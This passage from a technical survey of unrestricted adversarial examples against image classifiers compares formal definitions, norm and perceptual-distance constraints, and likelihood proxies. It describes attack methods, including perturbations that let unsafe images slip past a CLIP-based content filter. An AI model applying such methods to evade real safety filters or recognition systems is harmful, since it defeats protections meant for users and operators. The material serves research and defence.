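The label in the loss now changes with the image. The classifier's loss for "dog" on the dog photograph is close to zero, so the maximisation rules out that photograph without a separate condition. The recoloured cat keeps its loss of 2.3, and static is excluded because it isn't in N.

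The attacker can't run this version, because the oracle has no gradient and asking a panel of people at every step would be far too slow. Song and colleagues therefore fix y in advance, request an image of that class from a conditional generator, and have people check the results afterwards. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, do the same with a generator that they train to fool one particular classifier. Both attacks compute their losses as if the generator always produced the requested class. If the attacker requests a 0 but the generator produces a 6, and the classifier correctly answers 6, the loss on "0" is high and the search treats the image as a success. This is the same problem as with the dog photograph, and only the human check removes such images. The contest of Brown and colleagues also needs human judges, because the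 submitted images have no neighbouring test image to take a label from.

The meaning of a success rate also depends on whether the attacker receives a random reference image or can choose one, a question Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raise in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Suppose an attack works on 100 of 1,000 photographs. An attacker who receives one at random succeeds 10% of the time, while an attacker who can choose the photograph and test the attack beforehand always succeeds. Robust accuracy describes the random case. An attacker who builds images from scratch is closer to the attacker who chooses, because they can discard failures.

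### Which images count as adversarial

Several papers define unrestricted examples as a set instead of an optimisation problem. The set contains every successful image, while the solution to the optimisation problem is the image with the highest loss. A margin loss connects the two definitions. It is positive only when the label is wrong, so its maximum over the natural images of cats is positive exactly when some natural image of a cat fools the classifier. Cross-entropy gives no such guarantee, as the earlier three-label example showed.

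Song and colleagues define two sets. Let O be the images that look realistic to people, which are also the only images the oracle labels, and let T be a set of test images. With x for the reference and x' for the adversarial image, the sets are

perturbation-based: {x' ∈ O : for some x ∈ T, ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x) = o(x) = o(x') ≠ f(x')};

unrestricted: {x' ∈ O : f(x') ≠ o(x')}.

For the perturbation-based set, the classifier must label the reference image correctly, the true label must stay the same, and the classifier must mislabel the altered image. The unrestricted set requires only that the image be realistic and that the classifier mislabel it. Because the oracle labels only realistic images, o(x') = y already implies that x' is natural, so the completed problem does not need the separate condition x' ∈ N.

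Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, a paper on generating adversarial images with a diffusion model, use three sets. Their oracle labels every allowable image, realistic or not. I is the set of allowable images, and N is the set of natural ones:

natural: {x' ∈ N : f(x') ≠ o(x')};

constrained: {x + δ ∈ I : x ∈ N, ‖δ‖p ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ o(x + δ)};

unconstrained: {x' ∈ I : f(x') ≠ o(x')}.

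Dunn and colleagues use the same formula as Song and colleagues for unrestricted examples, but with an oracle that labels any input whose class is recognisable. An unrealistic image therefore counts if people can tell what it shows.

Three test images show the differences. The first is a clean test error, a photograph of a shark lying on sand, which the classifier gets wrong because it associates sharks with water. The second is a child's drawing of a cat that the classifier labels "dog". The third is a photograph of a cat that the classifier labelled correctly until an attacker changed each pixel value by at most 4/255. The table uses ε = 4/255 and applies when neither the shark photograph nor the drawing is within that distance of another suitable image.

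| Set | Shark on sand | Child's drawing | Perturbed cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, perturbation-based | no | no | yes |
| Song and colleagues, unrestricted | yes | no | yes |
| Collins and colleagues, natural | yes | no | no |
| Collins and colleagues, constrained | yes | no | yes |
| Collins and colleagues, unconstrained | yes | yes | yes |
| Dunn and colleagues, unrestricted | yes | yes | yes |

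Collins and colleagues count the shark photograph as a constrained adversarial example with a perturbation of zero, but Song and colleagues don't count it as perturbation-based, because the classifier was already wrong about it. The choice of definition changes the reported failure rates. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, the failure rate under attack is 24.7% by the constrained definition and 18.3% by the perturbation-based one, which leaves out images that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

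The two definitions also differ when a perturbation changes the true label. Suppose an attacker turns a 3 into an 8 within the budget and the classifier still labels it a 3. Collins and colleagues count this as a constrained example because the classifier misclassifies the new image. Song and colleagues exclude it from the perturbation-based set because the true label has changed, but include it in the unrestricted set if it looks realistic.

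Both papers claim that their sets are nested. For Collins and colleagues, every natural example is a constrained one and every constrained example is an unconstrained one. This follows from the definitions, because a natural example is a constrained example with δ set to zero, and the unconstrained definition only removes the limit on δ.

Song and colleagues claim that every perturbation-based example is also unrestricted, which follows from their definitions because they require both kinds to be realistic. They also call the unrestricted set a strict generalisation, meaning that it contains other examples as well. The definitions alone don't guarantee this, because with a large enough ε the perturbation-based set could include every misclassified realistic image whose class has at least one test image that the classifier labels correctly. At the values of ε researchers use, misclassified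 clean test images are enough to make the unrestricted set larger.

The realism requirement also excludes some results of ordinary norm-bounded attacks from the perturbation-based set. An MNIST digit covered in grey noise may be within the budget and fool the classifier, but it belongs to neither of Song and colleagues' sets if people find it unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues can include it, because a noisy digit is still recognisable. They say their unrestricted examples are a superset of conventional perturbation-based ones, which is right as long as the perturbation leaves a recognisable class. At ε = 0.5 on MNIST it may not, because the budget is large enough to turn any digit into a blank grey square.

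The oracle of Collins and colleagues must assign one of the K labels to every allowable image, including static, so whether a particular patch of static is an unconstrained adversarial example depends on an arbitrary choice of its "true" label. Their introduction requires the result of an unconstrained attack to lie close to the natural images, which would exclude both the static and the child's drawing, but their formal definition omits this requirement.

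Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020), in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, avoid the arbitrary choice by giving the oracle two extra answers, one for natural images outside the K classes and one for unnatural noise. This lets them define a kind of attack that none of the sets above describes properly. The attacker designs a company logo that looks ordinary to people, but a traffic-sign detector takes it for a danger sign. No traffic-sign label is correct for the logo, so o(x') = y can't hold for any of them. The attacker instead requires the oracle to answer "some other natural image" and lowers the loss on the label "danger sign".

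Such an attack makes sense only if the system can give a correct answer, as a detector can by returning "no sign found". A plain classifier must assign one of its K labels, so it is wrong about every logo, including those not designed to fool it.

### Closeness, invisibility and realism

A very small norm bound ensures that an adversarial example stays close to the original input, that the change is invisible, and that the result looks realistic. Without the bound, an attacker can keep some of these properties and give up others.

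The image x' is close to x if their pixel values differ little, and the change is invisible if someone comparing the two images cannot tell them apart. Realism depends only on x', which is realistic if someone who has never seen x would take x' for an ordinary image.

Gilmer and colleagues give an example of a change that is subtle but not close. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes hardly any visible difference, yet for most images it is a large change in any Lp norm. The digits that Goodfellow and colleagues altered with ε = 0.25 stay within the budget, but the noise is plain to see. The recoloured cat looks realistic, but it is neither close to the original nor indistinguishable from it. The child's drawing has none of the three properties.

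Invisibility is the strictest of the three. If people can't tell x' from a natural photograph x, then x' looks natural and has the same true label, so it satisfies both conditions of the completed problem. Closeness guarantees this only when ε is very small. Realism doesn't guarantee the same label, as the dog photograph showed. Closeness and invisibility both require a reference image, so an image built from scratch can't satisfy either.

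Papers often blur these distinctions. Chen and colleagues ask for imperceptible changes, but one of their examples is a hot-air balloon with a different texture under a sky of a different colour, which anyone with the original at hand would notice. In Pan and colleagues' example of minimal change, the attack alters the text on a coffee cup and the pattern in the coffee. Such changes are "imperceptible" only in the sense of realism, meaning that a viewer who hasn't seen the original would suspect nothing.

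*SCOOTER* criticises imprecise use of the term "unrestricted" and proposes a formal definition. The definition requires imperceptibility, and the label people most often give to x' must be the one they most often give to x. The label condition would still hold if 90% of people called x a wolf, but only 55% called x' a wolf and 45% called it a husky. Because the definition needs a reference image, it excludes, by design, attacks like that of Song and colleagues.

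Fooling a classifier is easier if the attacker gives up realism, and Dunn and colleagues measured how strongly the two goals conflict. They trained a generator on two losses at once, one for realistic images and one for fooling the classifier, and compared their gradients. When they started from an untrained generator, the gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions, whereas two random directions would have been almost perpendicular. The conflict was much weaker when they first trained the generator to produce realistic images and then added the loss for fooling the classifier.

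### What different attackers need

The attacker's goal determines which of these properties an attack can give up. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five degrees of freedom.

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that people can't detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an image and may change it visibly, but must keep its content. A picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
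- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may produce anything that people would take for a real input.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may produce anything that carries the required content, such as any picture of a cat or any program that does the intended damage.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may produce anything at all.

Someone who streams a boxing match illegally needs a content-preserving perturbation. The video has to get past copy-detection software, but invisibility and realism matter little because the viewers want the attack to succeed and will tolerate a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. The oracle condition is too weak for this attacker if the label is just "boxing", because the audience wants to see this particular match.

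Spam belongs to the content-constrained class. The sender must keep the advertisement readable but can draw the whole image from scratch, so there is no reference image. The image also doesn't have to look like a photograph. Dunn and colleagues' set of recognisable but possibly unrealistic images suits this attacker well.

Gilmer and colleagues give an example of a non-suspicious input in which a group of people have their faces on a list of banned visitors, and one of them tries to get past a camera in disguise while guards watch for anything odd. The disguise has to look like a real face, but it needn't resemble any particular photograph. The true label is hard to fit into the formal problem because it depends on who is behind the disguise, and a person who judges only the image may also be fooled.

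A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition has no such constraint on the input. Static is acceptable if it unlocks the phone, so the first answer in the cat example, which seemed absurd there, would suit this attacker.

The completed problem combines two of the five classes: the condition x' ∈ N describes a non-suspicious input, and o(x') = y describes a content-constrained one. It suits an attacker who must satisfy both, such as someone who replaces a stop sign with a manufactured one that drivers must still recognise and that shouldn't attract attention.

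Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need an indistinguishable perturbation and found no compelling example. Less visible changes can help an attacker deny responsibility or avoid detection for longer, but an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually make a visible one or start from another image. This is a reason to study unrestricted attacks, since the norm-bounded problem most closely matches attacks that require indistinguishable perturbations, the only class for which they found no convincing case.

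Their argument also applies to some unrestricted attacks. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction could put a bag over the stop sign or knock it down. The image then no longer shows a readable stop sign, so the condition o(x') = y fails. A classifier that detects no stop sign is correct, even though the car may still crash.

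## Why naturalness is hard to write as a constraint

Both conditions in the completed problem, x' ∈ N and o(x') = y, depend on what people would say about an image. An algorithm can't enforce them until someone replaces them with a calculation.

### What a solver needs

A solver can use a constraint in three ways. It can test whether an image is allowed and discard it if not, follow a gradient in small steps towards the feasible set, or project the image onto the nearest allowed one. For an L∞ ball, all three take almost no computation, and PGD's clipping step is the projection.

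People can judge whether an image belongs to the natural set, but they are slow. A ten-step attack on 1,000 photographs needs 50,000 judgements if five people judge each intermediate image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) needed people to label altered digits for *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Because human labels are expensive, the team made one set of images and tried every model on it instead of attacking each model separately.

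Estimating a gradient would require far more judgements. Doing so one pixel value at a time, as a naive query attack does, would take about 150,000 judgements per step for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, and changing a single value would hardly ever change the judge's answer. A projection would require a judge to give the pixel values of the nearest image that looks natural, which nobody can do.

Human feedback is more practical when images change only along a few chosen directions. *MAME* (2025) uses it to find how far an image can move along directions taken from a neural network's features before observers detect the change. But a 224 × 224 colour photograph can change in 150,528 independent directions.

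Even when a naturalness constraint has a formula, a solver may not be able to use it. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares matching patches of two images by brightness, contrast and pattern. Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, wanted to maximise a classifier's loss under a limit on SSIM, but that limit is not convex and can make the problem intractable. They split the index into a brightness factor and a factor for contrast and pattern, and limited each separately, which made the problem convex. On a test digit the brightness limit mattered little, so they replaced it with a requirement that the average brightness stay exactly the same. This rules out a uniform change in brightness, which their introduction gives as an example of a change that leaves an image looking much the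 same.

### Four meanings of "natural"

Authors who require x' to be natural may mean any of four things:

- close: x' lies within a small distance of the reference image;
- label-preserving: people give x' the same label as the reference;
- probable: x' is the kind of image that is common in the data;
- unsuspicious: x' is realistic in the sense defined above.

Suppose the reference is a photograph of a goldfinch, small in the frame, against a plain sky. In the table below, "close" means within an L2 distance of 35. The dataset contains many watermarked stock photographs but hardly any birds in offices.

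| Image | Close | Label-preserving | Probable | Unsuspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same photograph, slightly brighter all over | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same photograph with the bird painted out | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The same photograph with ten bright specks in the sky | yes | yes | no | no |
| A goldfinch on an office keyboard | no | yes | no | yes |
| A stock photograph of a goldfinch with a watermark | no | yes | yes | no |

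For any two of the four properties, the table has an image with the first but not the second, and vice versa. Enforcing one property in an attack therefore doesn't guarantee any of the others.

The properties also differ in how easy they are to compute. Closeness has an exact formula, and at least some types of generative model can estimate probability. The other two depend on human judgement, and researchers usually hope that inputs that are close or probable will also have them.

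### Norms err in both directions

A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Adding 0.1 to every value gives an L2 distance of

0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 38.8,

provided that no value was above 0.9 to begin with. The picture gets a little brighter and still shows the same thing.

Replacing a patch of 20 × 20 pixels affects 1,200 values, none of which can change by more than 1, so the L2 distance is at most √1,200 ≈ 34.6. The patch covers only 0.8% of the picture, but the goldfinch may fit inside it. Any L2 budget large enough for the brightening therefore also allows the attacker to erase the bird, while a budget of 35 allows the erasure but not the harmless brightening.

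L0 does worse on this pair, because the brightening changes all 50,176 pixels and the patch only 400. L∞ ranks the two correctly, at 0.1 for the brightening and up to 1 for the patch, but it fails on other changes. The one-pixel sideways shift mentioned earlier can change a value by almost 1 wherever black meets white. Changes with a small L∞ size can also alter what people see. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a pattern of at most 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet label. In another experiment they cite, changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10. Brightening by 0.1 amounts to 25.5/255, so an L∞ budget that permits it also permits changes that may make people see a different object, at least on small images.

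Tramèr and colleagues also made the L2 comparison on real photographs. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22. Random noise of the same L2 size left the goldfinch and the crab clearly visible. A classifier that treats all changes of that size alike will therefore either miss the pineapple or respond to noise.

Norms also give the same value wherever in the image a change falls. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, changed ten pixels of a photograph by the same amount in two different places. The change was hard to find on a cluttered desk but visible on a plain black bag. They therefore divided each change by the standard deviation of the pixel values around it. A change of 0.05 then counts as 5 where the standard deviation is 0.01, but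 only 0.2 where it is 0.25. The user still has to choose the limit on the total for each image, so the method still depends on human judgement.

### Small changes that alter the true label

Researchers have tested the assumption that changes within a norm budget keep the true label. They looked for changes that alter the label people give but not the label the classifier gives.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, started without any limit on distance. They built a classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image with d values into d numbers. K of these are the scores for the labels, and the rest don't affect which label it chooses. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the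 scores of the first for all 1,000 ImageNet labels. The classifier mislabelled 29.5% of ordinary test photographs, close to the 28.7% for VGG19, a standard network. A gradient search found similar images for ResNet-152, a conventional network.

Each of these pictures is also an adversarial example in the usual sense, because the classifier's label differs from the one people give. The attack counts as changing the classifier's answer if it starts from a picture of the same class, and as changing the true label if it starts from the other picture.

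The more damaging result for norm bounds came when Tramèr and colleagues restricted the changes to budgets in common use. For a given MNIST digit, their method takes the training images of other digits, shifts and rotates them slightly, and finds the one closest to the original. It then alters the original towards that image, within the budget. The L0 version also divides the difference between the two images into clusters of pixels and tries to change only some of them. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

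Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Change | Share of digits that got a new human label |
|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels on average when successful | 55% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, edited by hand | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, edited by hand | 88% |

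For the rows marked "by hand", one of the researchers changed digits in an image editor that enforced the budget. The gap between 37% and 88% suggests the automatic search misses most of the label-changing images within the budget, so its figures are better read as lower bounds.

A classifier with a certificate can be expected to misclassify such images, since the certificate guarantees that its answer will not change. Tramèr and colleagues tested one with a proven accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST for ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples, it gave the digit's original label 96% of the time but matched the human label only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it concerned the reference image's label, which people no longer gave to many of the altered images.

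Training for robustness reduced agreement with human labels. On the successful automatic examples at ε = 0.3, an undefended network matched the human label 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at the same budget never did. These percentages come from only about twenty images, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same tendency across a range of training budgets, including budgets below 0.1. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images helped, but the robust networks still matched human labels less often than the undefended one.

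*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) explains the effect with a classifier that first turns every pixel black if its value is below 0.5 and white if it is above. Most perturbations have no effect on this classifier. But if someone turns a 1 into a 4 by drawing the extra strokes in a grey just below 0.5, the black-and-white image stays the same. In the extreme case, a classifier gives the same answer to every input, so no perturbation can change its answer, but the classifier is useless.

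All the human trials used MNIST, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was the only image task on which classifiers had become robust to sizeable changes. With a perturbation budget of 4/255 on ImageNet, the problem is probably rare. It becomes more pressing at the larger budgets that unrestricted attacks aim for.

### A threshold on probability

If closeness is an inadequate constraint, an attacker could instead require x' to be probable under a generative model that assigns a probability density p(x) to every image. The constraint is then log p(x') ≥ τ for some threshold τ. It looks ideal because it needs no reference image, a computer can test it, and log p(x') has a gradient.

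The trouble is easiest to see with a model simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose that "natural" images are samples from a standard Gaussian with d = 150,528 dimensions, so that each value is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ‖x‖₂²/2.

The standard Gaussian density is highest at x = 0, which is a perfectly uniform image, but its samples look like static. The average of ‖x‖₂² over samples is d, so a typical sample lies d/2 = 75,264 nats below the peak, give or take about 274, and in practice no sample comes near it. (One nat corresponds to a factor of e in density.)

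Samples almost never fall in the dense region because it has so little volume. At half the typical distance from the centre, the log density is higher by 56,448 nats, but the volume of a thin shell is smaller by a factor of 2^150,528, or about 104,338 nats. The smaller volume far outweighs the higher density, so almost all samples lie in a thin shell about √d ≈ 388 from the centre.

A likelihood threshold low enough to accept typical samples also accepts the whole ball inside the shell where those samples lie. That ball includes the uniform image and static with most of its contrast removed, neither of which resembles a typical sample. An attacker who maximises a classifier's loss under this constraint can use any image in the ball.

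Density also depends on how the image is stored. Suppose a pixel's brightness is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1 everywhere. If a file format stores the square of the brightness, the density at a stored value u is 1/(2√u), which is 5 for a pixel of brightness 0.1 and about 0.56 for one of brightness 0.9. The dark pixel now has nine times the density of the bright one, although the images have not changed.

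Real generative models have shown a related failure. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained three kinds of model on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks. All three assigned higher likelihoods to images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to images like those they were trained on. A likelihood threshold that accepted most CIFAR-10 photographs would also have accepted the house numbers.

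Later papers draw different conclusions. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is most common when the unfamiliar images are "simpler" than the training images. If so, an attacker could presumably raise an image's likelihood by smoothing away its detail. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) attributes the failure to the models as well as to likelihood, which it calls a poor indicator of both image quality and unfamiliarity. It recommends comparing deep models with much simpler ones, such as a single Gaussian fitted to the data.

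*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offers the most constructive reply. It argues that familiar images should lie in the model's typical set, the counterpart of the thin shell, and need not lie where the density is highest. Its test therefore compares the likelihood of new images with the likelihoods usual for the model, and flags the images if the value is unusually low or unusually high. The test detected the unfamiliar datasets in several of the hard cases.

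The typicality test is weaker as a constraint on an attacker than this record suggests. In the Gaussian example, it checks only that ‖x‖₂ is close to 388. An image with one value of 388 and 150,527 zeros passes, because its log density matches that of an average sample. Images of house numbers aren't designed to pass the test, but an optimiser will choose an image like this one if it gives a higher loss.

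### How optimisation exploits a proxy

The same argument applies to any computable proxy, and it has four premises.

1. The solver treats every image that the proxy accepts as feasible.
2. Researchers have checked the proxy against human judgement on a limited collection of images, so elsewhere it may disagree with people.
3. Some of the images it accepts look wrong to people or have a different true label.
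4. The attack looks for the highest loss, and the loss tends to be higher on these wrongly accepted images than on the natural ones.

The attack will therefore tend to return one of the proxy's mistakes, almost regardless of how rare they are. If only one accepted image in a million is a mistake, a random draw will almost never find it, but a perfect maximisation will return it whenever it has the highest loss.

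Premise 1 describes how constrained optimisation works. The evidence for premise 2 comes mostly from a test called two-alternative forced choice, in which a person sees a reference image and two variants and picks the variant more similar to the reference. The standard learned similarity measure, LPIPS, compares two images by the activity they cause in the inner layers of an image classifier. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) reports that two versions of LPIPS scored 68.65% and 70.07% at predicting people's choices, against 73.9% for a human and 63% for plain L2 distance. This is good agreement, but the variants were made with ordinary distortions such as blur and noise, not designed to fool LPIPS.

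For premise 3, the harmful proxy error is assigning a small distance to two images that look different, because this lets an unnatural image into the feasible set and spoils the attack's result. Assigning a large distance to two images that look alike only rules out a harmless change that the attacker could have used.

Kettunen and colleagues searched for both. To find the harmful kind, they took a source image a and an unrelated target image b, and solved

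minimise ‖x − b‖₂² over x, subject to d(a, x) ≤ ε,

where d is LPIPS and ε is the LPIPS distance between a and a slightly noisy copy of it. This is the attacker's problem with a different objective. On 30 photographs, the search found images inside the LPIPS ball that looked nothing like the source. On average they were about 16 times as far from it, in L2 distance, as the noisy copy was.

Naturalness is hard to write as a constraint partly because LPIPS hardly responds to some changes. Kettunen and colleagues measured how fast it grows as an image changes slightly in different directions. On 64 × 64 images, the growth rate in the most sensitive direction was about 112 million times that in the least sensitive one. Because LPIPS grows with the square of a small change, a change in the least sensitive direction has to be about 10,000 times as large to produce the same distance.

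Other distances share this unevenness with LPIPS. *JLD* (2026) proposes a distance that counts only feature changes that affect a network's output. For eight reference images, it compares perturbations of the same nominal size, about 0.01 per pixel value. Some barely changed the new distance but raised LPIPS to 14.5 times its value for a random perturbation. Others raised the new distance 134-fold and LPIPS only 1.23-fold. An attacker constrained by one distance could therefore make changes that are large under the other. The comparison does not show which distance better matches human judgement.

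Newer measures have the same weakness. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tests several as filters for pornographic images. The filter gives a new image the class of the most similar picture in a labelled collection. With similarity measured by CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, the filter correctly flagged 91.6% of unsafe images. It flagged 4.2% after changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value, designed to bring the images' features closer to those of safe pictures, although the altered images still showed the same content. In another test, Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and maximised its CLIP similarity to a photograph. The result was noise that CLIP still rated as similar to the photograph.

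Premise 4 has the weakest support. In its favour, training lowers the classifier's loss on natural images and does little to control it elsewhere. In the earlier cat example, the static and the dog photograph both had far higher losses than the recoloured cat. But real attacks start from a natural image and stop early, so they may never reach the proxy's worst mistakes. If so, their results look natural partly because the search is weak, and more steps or a better optimiser could make the images less natural even though they still satisfy the constraint.

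### Can a better proxy escape the argument?

One response is to make the proxy robust. Kettunen and colleagues averaged LPIPS over random shifts, flips, colour changes and rescalings of both images, along with some changes to the network. The same search then got only 3 times as far from the source as the noisy copy, instead of 16 times as far. Each added type of transformation reduced the distance further.

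In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) went further and proved a bound. They first attacked DreamSim, a measure that combines three vision networks and was then the best at predicting human choices. It agreed with people on 96.16% of forced-choice questions. An attack that changed the reference image by an L2 distance of at most 2.0 reduced this to 0.93%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of 2.0 is about 1.3/255 per value.

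LipSim replaces DreamSim's networks with one that is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output never moves farther than its input. The network f gives each image a vector of length 1, and the distance d is one minus the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. For any images x₁ and x₂ and any change δ,

|d(x₁, x₂) − d(x₁ + δ, x₂)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

The cosine of two vectors of length 1 is their inner product, so the left-hand side equals |⟨f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩|. This can't exceed the length of f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁), which is at most ‖δ‖₂ because f is 1-Lipschitz.

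LipSim agreed with people on 85.58% of the unaltered questions, about ten points fewer than DreamSim, but it still agreed on 72.20% after changes of size 2.0. The proven figures are lower, with the best version guaranteed to answer 25.38% of the questions correctly at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42.

The bound implies that images close in L2 distance have a small LipSim distance. An attacker's constraint, however, needs the converse, that images with a small LipSim distance look alike. The proof doesn't guarantee this, because a network that gives every image the same vector also satisfies all its conditions. The distance between any two images would then be zero, so every image would satisfy the constraint. LipSim's training makes it much better than this network, but the proof doesn't guarantee that improvement.

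Croce and colleagues got weaker results for LipSim than Ghazanfari and colleagues had reported. At an L2 distance of 3, the more robust of two fine-tuned versions scored 53.1%, compared with the reported 61.84%. In the filter for pornographic images, the same version flagged only 26.2% of the altered unsafe images. Croce and colleagues built their own measures from CLIP and DINO networks that they trained on adversarial images. These measures have no proofs of robustness, but the best version still agreed with people on 87.2% of forced-choice questions under L∞ changes of 4/255. One version of their filter flagged 75.0% of the altered unsafe images. Before any tuning on human choices, the adversarially trained CLIP networks also agreed with people more often on unaltered images than the originals did, so robustness did not reduce accuracy in this case.

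Combining proxies helps too. An existing detector of unsafe images flagged 28.2% of the altered ones and Croce and colleagues' filter flagged 82.8%, but together they flagged 91.0%. The other 9% got through, and an attacker needs only one image to succeed. The combination also wrongly flagged most of the safe images that had been altered to trigger it.

A perfect proxy for the label condition would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues prove this for a distance aligned with the oracle, meaning that every image with the same true label as x is closer to x than every image with a different label. Given such a distance and one labelled image per class, anyone could classify a new image correctly by giving it the label of the closest one. A defender could use this classifier, which would have no adversarial examples.

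Alignment requires every photograph of a cat to be closer to every other cat than to any dog, which is stricter than most attacks need. An attacker needs only a region around x in which the label stays the same and the images look ordinary. For most photographs, a very small norm ball is such a region, and it is a differentiable constraint, so the claim that every differentiable proxy is open to attack is too strong. The claim holds much better for proxies loose enough to accept the brightened goldfinch or the recoloured cat. LPIPS is one of these looser proxies, and *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explicitly uses it as an approximation because the true perceptual distance can't be computed efficiently.

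## Perceptual distances and limited kinds of edit

An attacker who starts from a reference image can replace the norm bound with another constraint that a computer can evaluate. One option is to bound a distance that matches human vision more closely than a norm does. Another is to allow only edits that researchers consider harmless, such as a small rotation, and search for the one that raises the loss most.

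### SSIM as a constraint

For two matching patches X and Y with mean brightness μ, variance s² and covariance s_XY, the structural similarity index is

SSIM(X, Y) = [(2μ_Xμ_Y + c₁) / (μ_X² + μ_Y² + c₁)] · [(2s_XY + c₂) / (s_X² + s_Y² + c₂)].

The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers near zero. Identical patches score 1, and an image's score is the average over its patches.

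Suppose a patch has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding 0.1 to every pixel changes only the first factor, which falls to 0.6/0.61 ≈ 0.98. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 produces about the same L2 distance but lowers the second factor to 0.02/0.03 ≈ 0.67. In a busier patch with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same noise lowers that factor only to 0.18/0.19 ≈ 0.95. SSIM therefore falls less for uniform brightening, or for noise hidden by texture, than for noise in a smoother patch, even though all three changes have about the same L2 distance.

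Pochimireddy and colleagues fix the average brightness and limit only the second factor, requiring it to be at least 1 − ε². This confines the image to an L2 ball centred on a version of the reference with slightly more contrast. The ball's radius grows with the contrast of the reference. For ε = 0.11, a value they use on an MNIST digit, the radius is about 16% of the L2 distance between the reference and a uniform image of the same brightness (ignoring c₂). The attack approximates the loss by a linear function, finds the image in the ball that maximises this approximation, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

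On ImageNet photographs, they report that the attack fools a classifier much more often than similar methods at the same average SSIM. This is a weak test of invisibility, because an attack designed around SSIM should do well when invisibility is measured by SSIM. Like a norm, SSIM can also change sharply when fine texture shifts sideways by one pixel, because it compares patches at the same position.

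### LPIPS as a constraint

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, uses a version of LPIPS that works as follows.

1. Run the image through a classifier and record the output of each layer l, which is a grid of w_l × h_l positions with a list of numbers at each.
2. Rescale every list to length 1.
3. Divide the numbers from layer l by √(w_l h_l), so that layers with many positions don't dominate.
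4. Join all the numbers into one long vector, a(x).

The distance is then d(x, x') = ‖a(x) − a(x')‖₂. For a network with five recorded layers that contribute equally, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to turning every list by about 13 degrees. The original LPIPS also weights the numbers to fit human judgements, but Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi omit the weights to avoid having to collect such judgements.

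Their attack maximises a margin loss subject to d(x, x') ≤ ε. Projected gradient descent is harder here than with a norm, because neither the best step nor the projection has a cheap formula. Let g be the input gradient and J the matrix of derivatives of a(x) with respect to the pixels. For a small step δ, the change in LPIPS is about ‖Jδ‖₂, so the attacker solves

maximise gᵀδ subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η,

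where η is the step size. The solution is

δ = η (JᵀJ)⁻¹g / ‖J(JᵀJ)⁻¹g‖₂.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and the network's features respond ten times as strongly to the first as to the second. Let the loss gradient be g = (2, 1) and the LPIPS limit be η = 0.1. A step along the gradient can be at most (0.010, 0.005), which raises the loss by about 0.025. The best step is about (0.002, 0.098), which raises the loss by 0.102. This step barely changes the first pixel, even though the loss is more sensitive to it, because changing that pixel increases the LPIPS distance too quickly. Optimising in this way also favours changes that have little effect on the LPIPS distance, and Kettunen and colleagues showed that LPIPS can differ greatly from human judgements for such changes.

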